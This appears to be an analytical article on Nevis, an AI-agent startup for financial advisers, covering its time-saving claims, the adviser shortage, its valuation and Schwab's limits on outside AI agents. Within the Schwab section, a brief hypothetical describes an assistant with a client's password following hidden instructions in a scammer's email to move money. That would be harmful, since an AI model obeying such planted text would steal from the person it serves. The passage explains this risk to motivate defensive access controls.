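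The number seems to come from Schwab's *2026 RIA Benchmarking Study*, a survey of 1,236 firms that keep client assets at Schwab. The firms responded between January and March 2026, and Schwab did not verify their answers. To report an avoided hire, a firm has to guess what it would have done without AI, and a fast-growing firm could easily guess wrong.

If 9% is right, AI had not yet changed staffing at most firms. In the same survey, 83% said they used AI in some form, according to InvestmentNews' *AI enters RIA hiring and recruiting process, Schwab finds* (2026). Yet 75% had hired someone in 2025 and 75% planned to in 2026, about the same share as in every year since 2021. Lisa Salvi, who runs business consulting at Schwab's adviser division, points out that each firm might nonetheless be hiring for fewer roles.

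Most of these firms were using AI for simple tasks such as taking notes and drafting marketing material. Schwab found that only 31% of the top-performing firms and 19% of the others used it to automate manual workflows, so the survey can't show what effect agents like Nevis's would have if most firms adopted them. Salvi described one firm that had redesigned its meeting preparation around agents, with people still reviewing the results, and was saving 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. She did not name the firm or give its size, so the share of staff time saved is unknown.

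### What happens when researchers check the records?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned financial advisers to work with or without a tool like Nevis. The closest parallel is in medicine, where many doctors use AI scribes to write up patient appointments, roughly as an AI notetaker writes up client meetings. Hospital software also records how long doctors spend on their notes, so researchers can compare doctors' own accounts with these records.

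*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' own reports with software logs during a three-month pilot of an AI scribe at a medical group in Hawaii. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 doctors said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and at the end six did. But in the logs of the heaviest users, after-hours work fell only from 27 minutes a day to 24, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their total time writing notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour a week.

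The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered all the doctors, the logs covered only the 45 heaviest users, and there was no control group. But the heaviest users presumably saved the most time, so the doctors probably overestimated their savings. They also reported feeling much less rushed, and the work may have seemed shorter because it was easier. The advisers at Focus could have overestimated their savings for the same reason.

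Measured time savings can also shrink when a study includes a control group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of earlier studies, describes a study with 3,442 doctors. Time spent on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per appointment for doctors who used a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for doctors at the same organization who did not. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a saving of 30 seconds for scribe users, but 18 of those seconds were probably due to something other than the scribe.

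Other results are more favorable. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors spent 28% less time on a patient's notes when they used an AI scribe, after adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were. Using it for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save a doctor about 24 minutes, or 5% of the shift.

The study most relevant to Jump's 70% figure is *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated appointments. The scribe cut documentation time by 69%, almost the same saving the Focus advisers reported. But the appointments overall were not significantly shorter, and the doctors had to spend some time reviewing and editing the notes. A tool can therefore save a large percentage of the time spent on one task without making the working day much shorter.

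Advisers could well save more time than doctors. They do hours of paperwork after a meeting, where a doctor might do five minutes, and Nevis also opens accounts and prepares presentations. But these studies are a good reason to discount any estimate of time saved that is based only on what users say.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including financial advisers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for people who had started using AI chatbots and for similar people who had not. They found no measurable difference in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

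The chatbots could still have saved time, because people on a fixed 37-hour contract will probably still work 37 hours if their tasks get faster. In the study, 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Some of those tasks were created by AI, such as checking its output. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported an average time saving of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

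Workers saved more time when their employers supported chatbot use. But even where a firm encouraged chatbots, provided its own and trained people to use them, only 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, or at least the five hours a week that Nevis expected on average. These were general chatbots from 2024, much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so 3% is better treated as a low starting point than as a forecast for Nevis.

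### The projected shortage

Grigera Naón links the funding round to a shortage of advisers projected in *The looming advisor shortage in US wealth management*, a 2025 paper by the consulting firm McKinsey. The paper estimates that 110,000 advisers will retire within a decade and that by 2034 the United States will have about 100,000 fewer advisers than it needs.

It is tempting to assume that the retirements cause the shortage, since the two numbers are so similar. But McKinsey expects new recruits to replace nearly all the retirees. You can roughly reproduce its result as follows:

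- The 110,000 retirees are 38% of current advisers, so there are about 290,000 advisers in total.
- They have 53 million client relationships, or about 183 each.
- McKinsey expects 67 million to 71 million relationships by 2034. At 183 each, these would need 366,000 to 388,000 advisers.
- It expects the number of advisers to fall by 0.2% a year, which would leave about 284,000.

The gap is 82,000 to 104,000 advisers, close to McKinsey's own range of 90,000 to 110,000. The fall in the number of advisers contributes only about 6,000 of it, and growing demand accounts for the rest. (Retirement may matter more than this suggests, because the people leaving look after 42% of the industry's assets and a new recruit can't replace an experienced adviser immediately.)

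The main doubt is therefore about the demand forecast, which implies that client relationships will grow by 2.4% to 3% a year. McKinsey says they grew by only 1.8% a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, the same calculation would give a shortage of about 62,000 advisers. McKinsey expects faster growth because the number of households with at least $500,000 to invest is rising by 4% to 5% a year.

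The supply forecast could also be too low. McKinsey expects the number of advisers to fall, after growth of 0.3% a year over the past decade. But at firms that recruit and train their own agents, about 24% of advisers left in a year and the total still grew by 2%, according to figures cited by LOMA, an insurance industry education group. These firms are only one part of the industry, and not the part that Nevis serves.

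Each adviser would have to serve 29% to 37% more clients to close the gap through productivity alone. McKinsey thinks an increase of 10% to 20% is achievable over ten years, through measures including AI, teamwork and centralized marketing. It expects the rest to come from 30,000 to 80,000 additional advisers, far more than the 8,000 the industry added in the past decade. It estimates that generative AI could save 6% to 12% of advisers' time, as part of the productivity gain.

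The table below shows how much different savings would help if all 284,000 advisers made them and spent every saved hour on new clients.

| Scenario | Hours saved per 40-hour week | Extra client capacity | Equivalent number of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish chatbot users in 2024 | 1.2 | 3% | 9,000 |
| McKinsey's estimate for generative AI | 2.4–4.8 | 6–14% | 18,000–39,000 |
| Nevis's earlier expected average | 5 | 14% | 41,000 |
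| Nevis's current maximum | 10 | 33% | 95,000 |

The shortage would roughly disappear only if every adviser in the country saved the maximum time Nevis cites. Nevis's earlier average saving would cover less than half of the gap, which would still be a big contribution from one kind of software. The real numbers would be lower in every row, because some advisers won't use AI and others will spend the saved time on existing clients or go home earlier.

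Even large time savings might not help the people who most lack advice. According to Tenenbaum, teams spend about 17 hours a year on an established client who pays less than $2,500, and 62 hours on one who pays $40,000 or more. The smaller client brings in at most $147 per hour of work and the larger one at least $645. That gives a firm with spare hours good reason to look for another wealthy client, and Nevis's customers mostly serve wealthy people already. So AI could ease the overall shortage of advisers while a family with $100,000 in savings still struggles to find one.

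### Would clients ask an AI instead?

The shortage could also disappear if enough people stopped wanting human advisers. In McKinsey's projection, if about a quarter of the client relationships expected in 2034 went to AI instead, the remaining advisers could handle the rest without any gain in productivity.

Investors were thinking of something like this on 22 September 2026, when shares in LPL and Schwab each fell by more than 6%. They feared that AI financial planning would push down the percentage fees that advisers charge. Kelly (2026), in *Fear of Meta’s Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*, attributes the fall partly to how quickly consumers were adopting Muse, an AI application from Meta. It was the second such fall of the year, and the first followed Altruist's launch of a tax planning tool.

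The share prices are weak evidence that clients are leaving. They reflect what investors expect, and Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, told the Wall Street Journal that no single agent was overturning the industry overnight. Ryan also pointed out a separate threat. Brokers profit from the cash that clients leave sitting in their accounts, and an agent could move it somewhere better. Schwab could lose that income even if every client kept a human adviser. (Schwab has since blocked Muse from moving its clients' money.)

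Some evidence suggests that people still want human advice. In McKinsey's survey of affluent households, almost 80% said they would rather pay at least half a percentage point more for a human than use a customized digital service costing about 0.1% of their assets. For someone with $500,000, that is at least $2,500 more a year. The share of investors who wanted broad advice on their finances also rose, from 29% in 2018 to 52% in 2023. But people often say they will pay for things they don't end up buying, and the digital advice they had seen by 2023 was far less capable than what they can use now.

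The firms in Schwab's survey kept 97% of their clients in 2025, as they had for a decade. Anyone could ask a chatbot about their pension by then, but apparently few clients had dropped their adviser as a result. However, the survey ended months before Muse alarmed investors, and it can't count people who would once have hired an adviser but asked an AI instead.

Swan also argues that AI will make human advice more important. One possible reason, given in McKinsey's *US wealth management in 2035*, is that loneliness could make younger people value a personal relationship with an adviser more. A chatbot could also prompt someone to think about their retirement for the first time, and they might then want a person to check its answer. These are reasonable guesses, but neither Swan nor McKinsey offers data showing that people who use AI become more likely to hire an adviser.

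Nevis may soon offer AI directly to its customers' clients, according to Anthropic's page. This could save advisers a lot of phone calls about account balances and tax forms, and it would also get clients used to asking the software first.

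## What do the growth figures and the valuation measure?

With the funding round, Nevis reported that assets on its platform had risen from $50 billion to $700 billion in 2026 and were growing by about $75 billion a month. It has about 20 customers. Nevis also said that its agents had completed over 100,000 tasks and that its revenue had grown more than 25-fold. It has not said how much revenue it makes, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish accounts.

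### Assets on the platform

The asset figure is the total managed by advisory firms that use the software, according to Grigera Naón. If a firm that manages $24 billion signs up, the total can rise by that amount even if only a few of its advisers log in.

A Tech Funding News article reposted on Simplify instead describes the $700 billion as assets managed on the platform. Grigera Naón's definition is more likely to be right, because Nevis described the $50 billion figure it introduced in December 2025 as the client assets its customers represented.

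Other companies that sell to advisers also cite the total assets those advisers oversee. The investment bank FT Partners describes CAIS, a marketplace for alternative investments, as serving 65,000 advisers who oversee about $8.5 trillion. Most of that money is presumably in ordinary shares and bonds that were not bought through CAIS.

Tandems seems to count assets more narrowly than Nevis does. Almazora reports that Tandems has $80 billion across 2.7 million accounts, or about $30,000 per account. Its customers include Wells Fargo and Scotiabank, which each manage far more than $80 billion, so Tandems is probably counting only the accounts its software handles. If it used Nevis's method, its total might well be larger than Nevis's.

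Jump (2026) reported more than 21,000 advisers on its platform in January. A count of advisers is a better guide to how widely they use a product, although it doesn't show how often. Nevis has not published an equivalent count.

### How much of the rise is Focus?

Cohen puts the client assets of Focus Financial Partners at more than $570 billion. If Nevis counts all of it, Focus alone accounts for about 88% of the $650 billion rise. Nevis has not broken down the total by customer, so this is an inference, but the timing is consistent with it. Focus announced the contract on 15 October 2026, and the $700 billion figure was public by 19 October.

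Counting Focus's full $570 billion makes the total slightly too high once the other known customers are included. AlTi, which signed up in May, has $90 billion. Adding that and Focus's figure to the original $50 billion gives $710 billion, before counting IEQ Capital or anyone else who joined in 2026.

Nevis may have used an older figure for Focus. In *Focus Announces Acquisition of EverNest Financial Advisors*, Focus Financial Partners gave its advised assets as more than $500 billion on 1 January 2026. Nevis may instead count only Focus Partners Wealth, which has about $182 billion.

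| Amount counted for Focus | Share of the $650 billion rise | Total for all other customers |
|---|---|---|
| $570 billion (whole company, October) | 88% | $130 billion |
| $500 billion (whole company, January) | 77% | $200 billion |
| $182 billion (Focus Partners Wealth only) | 28% | $518 billion |

Nevis's earlier totals would settle this if it had published them regularly. The closest thing is a job advert from mid-2026, before the Focus deal. In Nevis's *Deployment Strategist, Enterprise*, the company says it is putting agents into institutions that manage "hundreds of billions of dollars". That should mean at least $200 billion, which rules out the first row if you take it literally. (Job adverts are not the place to look for careful accounting.)

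The second row fits best. It leaves $60 billion for IEQ Capital and the other new customers, after subtracting the original $50 billion and AlTi's $90 billion. The third row is possible, but about 15 customers would need to manage roughly $25 billion each, slightly more than United Capital does, and it is one of the few customers Nevis names. Focus Financial Partners says the contract also covers its other business units, so there is no obvious reason to leave their assets out.

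If so, most of the $700 billion belongs to a customer that was still connecting the software to its other systems. Focus did not tell Cohen how many of its advisers would get access.

### Is Nevis adding $75 billion every month?

A rise of $650 billion takes 8.7 months at $75 billion a month, or roughly from the start of January to late September. The monthly figure therefore looks like the whole year's increase divided by the number of months.

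A monthly average dominated by one contract is a poor predictor of future growth. If Focus contributed $500 billion, all the other customers added $150 billion, or about $17 billion a month. To keep adding $75 billion a month, Nevis would need another customer the size of Focus every seven months, and very few advisory firms are that large.

Nevis said in an older job advert, *Applied AI Engineer*, a copy of which was online in January 2026, that it had reached $50 billion in nine months and was on track for over $100 billion "by the end of this year". If that meant 2025, as the nine months suggest, Nevis probably missed the target, because it was still reporting "more than $50 billion" that December. If it meant 2026, Nevis expected to add less in the whole year than it now says it adds in a month.

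The total can also change without Nevis selling anything. A 10% rise in the value of its customers' investments would add $70 billion, nearly a month's growth at the reported rate. Focus keeps buying other advisory firms, whose clients' assets would then count toward the total. The total can also fall. AlTi described itself as a $93 billion firm before its first-quarter results and a $90 billion firm afterwards.

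### Revenue, tasks and customers

Revenue is a better measure of a software business than its customers' assets, because customers have to decide that the product is worth paying for. But a 25-fold increase is hard to judge without the starting figure. Growing from $100,000 to $2.5 million is much easier than growing from $2 million to $50 million, though both are 25-fold increases. Nevis had been selling its software for about a year at most when 2026 began, so its starting revenue may have been small.

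It is also unclear which revenues Nevis is comparing. Stanciuc reports that the growth happened "this year", so Nevis may have compared its income so far in 2026 with its income in 2025. But startups more often multiply the latest month's subscription revenue by 12 and call the result annual recurring revenue. Some also include contracts that customers have signed but not started paying for.

If Nevis counts signed contracts, a large part of the 25-fold increase could come from a single deal with Focus. According to Morning Tick, Focus called the deal a "significant investment" in Nevis's technology but gave no terms.

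If it doesn't, the growth is more impressive, because revenue rose 25-fold while the assets of its other customers rose about fourfold, from $50 billion to $200 billion. Nevis would then be earning about six times as much per dollar of client assets as it did in December. That could happen if its first customers began with small trials and then bought the software for their whole firms.

The number of tasks is the only published figure that measures use. If each of the 100,000 tasks would have taken a person 15 minutes, the agents would have saved 25,000 hours, or about as much as 50 advisers each saving ten hours a week for a year. At an hour per task, it would be about 200 advisers. This estimate leaves out time saved by the meeting tools if Nevis doesn't count their output as operational tasks, but it suggests that the agents had done a fairly small amount of work for firms with $700 billion.

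Use may be growing quickly, though. The mid-2026 job advert mentions deploying agents that handle "thousands of advisor tasks per day". At 2,000 tasks a day, the agents would complete 100,000 in under two months.

Nevis's twenty customers are a tiny share of the 16,544 advisers registered with the SEC. Nevis says it works only with the largest and fastest-growing firms, so the small number is partly a choice. Large firms bring in more money per sale, but Nevis also depends more on each one. Losing Focus would cut the asset total by about 70%, based on the estimate above. Revenue could fall by more or less than that, depending on what Focus pays.

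### The two valuations

Nevis has not announced a valuation for either of its last two rounds. The $200 million figure for the Series A comes from a Bloomberg report. *Nevis, which develops AI agents to automate wealth advisers' grunt work*, from Ben's Bites, reproduces that report's headline. The $500 million figure for the Series B comes from Grigera Naón's unnamed source.

A startup's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It can be pre-money, which excludes the cash investors are putting in, or post-money, which includes it. InvestmentNews describes the $200 million valuation as post-funding, so the $35 million bought 17.5% of the company. Grigera Naón does not specify whether the $500 million is pre-money or post-money, but her statement that the round "puts" the valuation at that level suggests post-money.

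If the $500 million valuation is post-money, the new investors paid $70 million for 14% of Nevis, and the company was worth $430 million before the round. The earlier shareholders' stake therefore rose from $200 million to $430 million, or 2.15 times its previous value. Tech Funding News gives the increase as 2.5 times, but part of that is the new cash. If the $500 million is pre-money, the investors got 12.3%, and 2.5 is correct.

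The $500 million valuation is based on the share price a few investors agreed to pay for a minority stake, not on an offer for the whole company. Venture investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a low price, so the founders' and employees' shares are probably worth less than the valuation implies.

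Investors often compare young software companies by dividing the valuation by annual revenue. If Nevis's revenue rose 25-fold between the two rounds while its valuation rose 2.5-fold, the price per dollar of revenue fell by 90%. Series B investors would then have gotten much more existing business for their money than Series A investors, who were mostly paying for the founders and an early product.

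The actual fall may have been larger. The Series A investors probably agreed their price some months before the December 2025 announcement, and revenue was presumably lower then than at the start of 2026.

### What might the revenue be?

The table shows what different revenues would imply, assuming exactly 25-fold growth and 20 customers.

| Revenue now | Average per customer | $500 million as a multiple of revenue | Revenue before the 25-fold rise | $200 million as a multiple of that revenue |
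|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $250,000 | 100 | $200,000 | 1,000 |
| $8 million | $400,000 | 62.5 | $320,000 | 625 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 50 | $400,000 | 500 |
| $25 million | $1.25 million | 20 | $1 million | 200 |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | 10 | $2 million | 100 |

The $8 million row uses the multiple for FINNY, a startup whose AI software finds potential clients for advisers. FINNY raised $17 million at a $150 million valuation. The January issue of Kitces.com's technology column, *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026), estimates FINNY's revenue at $2.4 million, because the startup reported 400 customers and charges $6,000 a year. The valuation was therefore 62.5 times revenue, which the column calls "eye-popping".

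The $10 million row matches the revenue that Mathews reported as typical at Series B. Revenue near that level seems plausible for Nevis, but this is a guess. Revenue of $50 million would be surprising, because Nevis would have needed $2 million in revenue at the end of 2025, when it had about 30 staff and had just come out of stealth. Revenue of $5 million would make the Series B very expensive, even compared with FINNY.

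If Nevis had annual revenue of $10 million, it would earn about $14 a year for every $1 million of assets on its platform. An advisory firm that charges 1% earns $10,000 on the same amount.

### Other companies' funding rounds

Savvy Wealth, which also builds AI agents for advisers in New York, appears to be a close match for Nevis. It raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation in September 2026, but Cohen (2026) reports in *Savvy Wealth lands $100M to scale AI agents for advisors* that the company expects more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, so its valuation is less than six times its expected revenue. At that multiple, Nevis would need revenue of over $83 million to be worth $500 million.

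The reason for the difference is that Savvy owns an advisory firm. It has more than 150 advisers who manage $9 billion, and 1% of that is $90 million, so most of its revenue is probably client fees. A large part of those fees normally goes to the advisers who look after the clients. A software company keeps much more of each dollar because serving another customer costs it relatively little, and investors will therefore pay more for its revenue. (Nevis may keep less than most, since it lends its customers engineers and has to pay for the AI models.)

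Comparing Savvy and Nevis by assets would be even more misleading. Savvy's valuation is 6.7% of the assets it manages, and Nevis's is 0.07% of the assets on its platform.

Pave Finance sells software for building and managing client portfolios. It raised a little over $15 million at a pre-money valuation of $100 million, according to *Pave Finance secures $15 million in oversubscribed series A* (Almazora, 2026). It was therefore valued at about $115 million including the new money, and it sold about 13% of the company, almost the same share as Nevis sold. Nevis was valued at more than four times as much, although it is three years younger.

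Pave is ahead on connections, with more than 170 custodians already integrated. But its investors were mostly advisory firms, company insiders and former financial executives, while Nevis's included several large venture funds. Venture funds need a few of their companies to become enormous, so they will pay more for a company that might.

| Company | What it sells | Latest reported round | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
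|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevis | Software for advisory firms | $70 million | $500 million | Unknown |
| Savvy Wealth | Financial advice, using its own software | $100 million | $600 million | Less than 6 |
| Pave Finance | Portfolio software | $15 million | $100 million pre-money | Unknown |
| FINNY | Software for finding clients | $17 million | $150 million | About 62.5 |

Investors also placed high valuations on companies making similar software for banking. Model ML, a London startup that makes AI agents for bankers, raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in November, according to *Model ML raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation for AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Nevis's valuation is therefore not unusual for 2026, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because enthusiasm for AI could be raising all of these valuations.

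### How large is the market?

ICONIQ begins its case for investing in Nevis by calling wealth management a "$50 trillion industry". That must be the amount clients have invested, and software companies receive a very small part of it. If Nevis had revenue of $10 million a year, it would earn about $14 per $1 million of client assets on its platform. At that rate, all $50 trillion would bring in about $700 million a year.

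You can also estimate the market by multiplying the number of buyers by a price. The Kitces.com column assumes that about 100,000 American advisory firms, including some brokers' representatives who choose their own software, could buy a product like FINNY's. If all of them paid FINNY's price of $6,000 a year, they would spend $600 million a year.

This figure is probably too low for Nevis, whose product does more and whose customers are much larger than the average firm. If the software cost $6,000 a year for each adviser rather than each firm, the market would be worth about $1.7 billion, since the country has roughly 290,000 advisers. But many of them work for banks and brokers that choose software centrally or write their own.

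A third approach is to estimate how much the software could save. In their March column, Henry-Moreland and Kitces suggest that hiring fewer support staff might save a firm about 5% of its revenue. If an average adviser brings in $500,000 a year, about what Tenenbaum found for a solo adviser with support, the saving would be $25,000. If the firm paid a fifth of that to the software company, that would be $5,000 per adviser, or $1.45 billion across the country.

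| Method | Calculation | Market per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per firm | 100,000 × $6,000 | $600 million |
| Price per adviser | 290,000 × $6,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Share of staff savings | 290,000 × $500,000 × 5% × 20% | $1.45 billion |

All three figures are based on every firm or adviser buying, so any one company's revenue would be much smaller. They are also sensitive to the other assumptions. For example, the last figure would drop to $580 million if firms saved 2% of revenue instead of 5%.

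### Saving on staff or adding clients?

Henry-Moreland and Kitces conclude that reducing overhead could be a multimillion-dollar business but probably not a billion-dollar one, mainly because a firm can't cut more than it spends. Software that helped advisers bring in more revenue would not have that limit, and they think the size of Nevis's Series A only makes sense if investors expect its software to do that.

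The first part seems right, but the conclusion is a little too pessimistic. If Nevis won 10% of a $1.45 billion market, its revenue would be $145 million. At ten times revenue, a much lower multiple than FINNY's, Nevis would be worth $1.45 billion. A finite market can support the current valuation, provided that the 5% saving is real and competitors don't push the price down.

Staff savings alone seem less likely to produce the returns venture investors hope for. If EQT Ventures wanted Nevis to become ten times as valuable, at $5 billion, Nevis would need $500 million of revenue at the same multiple. That is about a third of the market on this estimate and more than 80% on the lowest one.

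Boidock, writing for Sequoia, argues that advisers will use the time they save to serve more people, and Carolina Brochado of EQT Ventures, another investor, has said that Nevis helps firms "serve more clients and scale efficiently". Saving five hours a week would let an adviser take on 14% more clients. If the adviser currently brings in $500,000 and the new clients paid as much as the old ones, the firm would earn another $70,000. That is nearly three times the $25,000 saving on staff, so Nevis could charge more for this than for the staff saving.

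But if the firm can't find those clients, the benefit is again limited to what it saves on salaries. Nevis would be in a stronger position if it also replaced some of the other programs its customers pay for, because it could then charge for those functions too. At present it mostly works on top of those programs, and in their November column Henry-Moreland and Kitces ask how many firms will want to buy more software.

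Nevis has a reasonable chance of selling to the biggest firms first. Almazora's article on Pave cites a study by Astraeus Wealth of more than 6,384 independent advisory firms. As of March 2026, only 6% of them disclosed any use of AI in their regulatory brochures, including 16% of firms managing $5 billion to $25 billion and 5% of those managing less than $1 billion. Many more use AI without disclosing it, judging by the 83% in Schwab's survey, but the larger firms seem to be further ahead.

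Those firms also have the most reason to build their own software. InvestmentNews' *RIAs are building and investing in data warehouses and in-house AI tools* explains that most firms are better off licensing software that meets nearly all their needs. But if a product lacks even 5% of what a firm wants, the gap can become expensive when hundreds or thousands of employees have to work around it. Nevis's advert for deployment staff describes its target customers as firms managing from $10 billion to more than $500 billion. For the largest of these, writing the software in-house may be a realistic alternative.

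## Why did Schwab invest in Nevis while blocking other AI agents?

An advisory firm needs Schwab's permission to open accounts there with AI software, even if the firm wrote the software itself. As the custodian, Schwab keeps the official record of what each client owns, so an agent can change an account only if Schwab's systems accept the change. Nevis needs that permission to open accounts, which is the first job Focus wants it to do.

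Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on 15 October 2026 that the company was blocking AI agents that tried to log in on behalf of clients. Eleven days later, Nevis announced Schwab's investment, and Stanciuc pointed out the contrast.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The blocked agents sign in as the client with the client's password, and Schwab can't control what they do next. Nevis works for advisory firms that already have a contract with Schwab, and it presumably reaches Schwab's systems in approved ways.

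### What Schwab blocks and what it allows

At IMPACT, Schwab's conference for advisers, Wurster said a particular AI agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). This is a tiny number for a company with more than 48 million client accounts. Wurster concluded that few clients want to give an agent their passwords.

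That may be right, but the count includes only the attempts Schwab detects, and an agent working through the client's own browser can look a lot like the client. Muse, the Meta agent that alarmed investors, was only a month old, so October's figures are a poor guide to how many people will want to use such agents in a year.

Schwab gives some AI models access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The owner of the data decides what a connected model may do. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a small trial in which traders can connect one AI model to Schwab. Schwab checks the traders' identities itself and doesn't let the model move money. It plans to add more models and clients in the coming months.

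The ban on moving money doesn't cover trading. Wurster said some clients were already trading through language models and Schwab's APIs, its official connections for other programs. Schwab is probably stricter about transfers because money sent to a thief may be gone for good. A bad trade can also cost a client a lot, but whatever is left stays in the account.

Advisory firms get less freedom than those traders when they use Claude for Financial Advisors, Anthropic's product for the industry. Schwab was the only custodian to take part in its launch, according to *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* (Salinger, 2026). Schwab has limited Claude to read-only access, so it can look up a client's holdings but can't change them or submit a form.

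### Why Schwab objects to outside agents

Wurster cites security and liability as reasons for blocking outside agents. Neither Schwab nor the client can control a third party's agent, and it is unclear who would be responsible if something went wrong, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Wurster's Bloomberg interview. Schwab objects to agents that use a client's credentials and run inside its systems without its control. It does not object to AI in general, and introduced its own assistant for retail investors, Charley, in September.

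Schwab also has a commercial reason to keep agents away from transfers, because it earns income on clients' idle cash. Wurster doesn't mention this. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could cause a kind of bank run by moving this cash wherever it earns most, as reported in 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, compared with about 0.1% for the average American checking account. On $50,000, the difference is at least $1,600 a year.

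The chief executive of Wells Fargo called this fear completely overblown, because customers can already switch to a better rate online in a few minutes. But most of them don't bother, and an agent would do it for them. The security argument alone is strong enough to justify Schwab's ban, but Schwab will be in no hurry to lift it because it also protects the company's income.

### Passwords and controlled connections

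Suppose Ruth, the retired client from the account-opening example, asks an AI assistant whether she can afford a new roof. The assistant needs her Schwab balance to answer, so she gives it her password.

The assistant signs in to Schwab's website with Ruth's password, so Schwab treats it as Ruth. It only needs to read one number, but it can now do anything Ruth can do on the site, including selling her shares. If it also reads her email, a scammer could send her a message with hidden instructions to transfer the money. The assistant might follow them, and Schwab's log would show that Ruth made the transfer.

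A controlled connection usually works like this:

- The assistant sends Ruth to a Schwab page, where she signs in and agrees to share her data. The assistant never sees her password.
- Schwab gives the assistant a token, a long string of characters that works as a limited pass.
- The assistant asks Schwab's MCP server which tools it may use. The list might include one for reading balances and none for transfers.
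- The assistant sends its request with the token, and the server checks both before it answers.

If the scammer now sends a message telling the assistant to transfer Ruth's money, the assistant can't, because it has no tool for making transfers. Schwab's ordinary software enforces this limit without involving the language model, so even a persuasive message can't get around it.

| | Client's password | Connection the custodian controls |
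|---|---|---|
| Who proves their identity | The agent poses as the client | The client signs in with the custodian, and the agent has its own token |
| What the agent can do | Anything the client can do online | Only what the custodian's tools allow |
| What the log shows | Actions by the client | Actions by a named application on the client's behalf |
| Who can cut it off | The client, by changing the password, or the custodian, if it detects the agent | Either of them, by cancelling the token |

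Schwab has not published the full design of its connection. Wurster has said Schwab controls how clients sign in and when models can connect. The controlled channels also let Schwab check requests and limit what outside systems do, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026).

MCP doesn't make the model itself more reliable. A read-only assistant could still misread Ruth's balance and tell her to go ahead with the roof. It could also leak her data, since the scammer could use the message to request a copy of her account details instead of a transfer. This matters more for an advisory firm, where one connection may cover every client.

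Lisa Salvi of Schwab's adviser division tells firms to find out whether an agent can read, write or delete data before using it. She also advises them mostly to avoid starting with client data, Burton reports. That advice is hard to apply to Nevis, because almost everything it does requires client data. Salvi gave the interview at IMPACT, the same week Nevis announced Schwab's investment.

### JPMorgan's refusal and Robinhood's gamble

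JPMorgan Chase took a similar position to Schwab's two days earlier. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*. A spokesperson added that the bank turns away agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which pass account data from a bank to other apps. Muse already uses one of these providers, Plaid, to collect balances and transactions.

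JPMorgan's refusal therefore covers logging in and acting on an account, but a customer may still be able to show an agent the data. Citigroup also bars outside agents from logging in and making transactions, while Bank of America wants a person to authorize any transfer out. Barmann (2026) reports in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that some banks are rewriting their terms of service to ban agents after seeing unauthorized activity.

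Robinhood, a broker popular with people who trade on their phones, does allow outside agents. It announced in May that customers could use them to buy and sell shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital chose in August to let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but they must approve each one.

| Firm | Can an outside AI model see account data? | Can it trade? | Can it move or spend money? |
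|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab | Yes, through approved connections | For some clients, through Schwab's channels | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Through data sharing the customer authorizes | No | No |
| Scalable Capital | Yes | Yes, with approval of each trade | No |
| Robinhood | Yes | Yes, without approval of each trade | Yes, by credit card |

Robinhood's business helps explain its choice. It earns much of its revenue when customers trade, so it benefits from agents that trade often. Schwab looks after $13.3 trillion, including many people's retirement savings, and has more to lose from a widely reported theft than to gain from extra trading.

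These policies may look dated fairly soon. Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a protocol called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. That would solve the problem of agents posing as clients, but Schwab would still have to decide what agents that identify themselves may do.

### What Schwab gets from the investment

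Jon Beatty, the head of Schwab Advisor Services, said the investment would help advisers work more efficiently, "increase their capacity and ultimately serve more investors", Almazora reports. Schwab has a direct interest in this because advisers who keep their clients' money at Schwab will probably bring their new clients there too.

Schwab also needs advisory firms to stay. Its in-house advice business, Schwab Wealth Advisory, has grown from four offices to around 25, and some RIAs worry that it competes with them. Wurster told them at IMPACT that those offices serve only existing Schwab clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab tells RIAs its wealth arm isn't 'competing for new business'*). Investing in better software for RIAs is a good way to show that Schwab still supports them.

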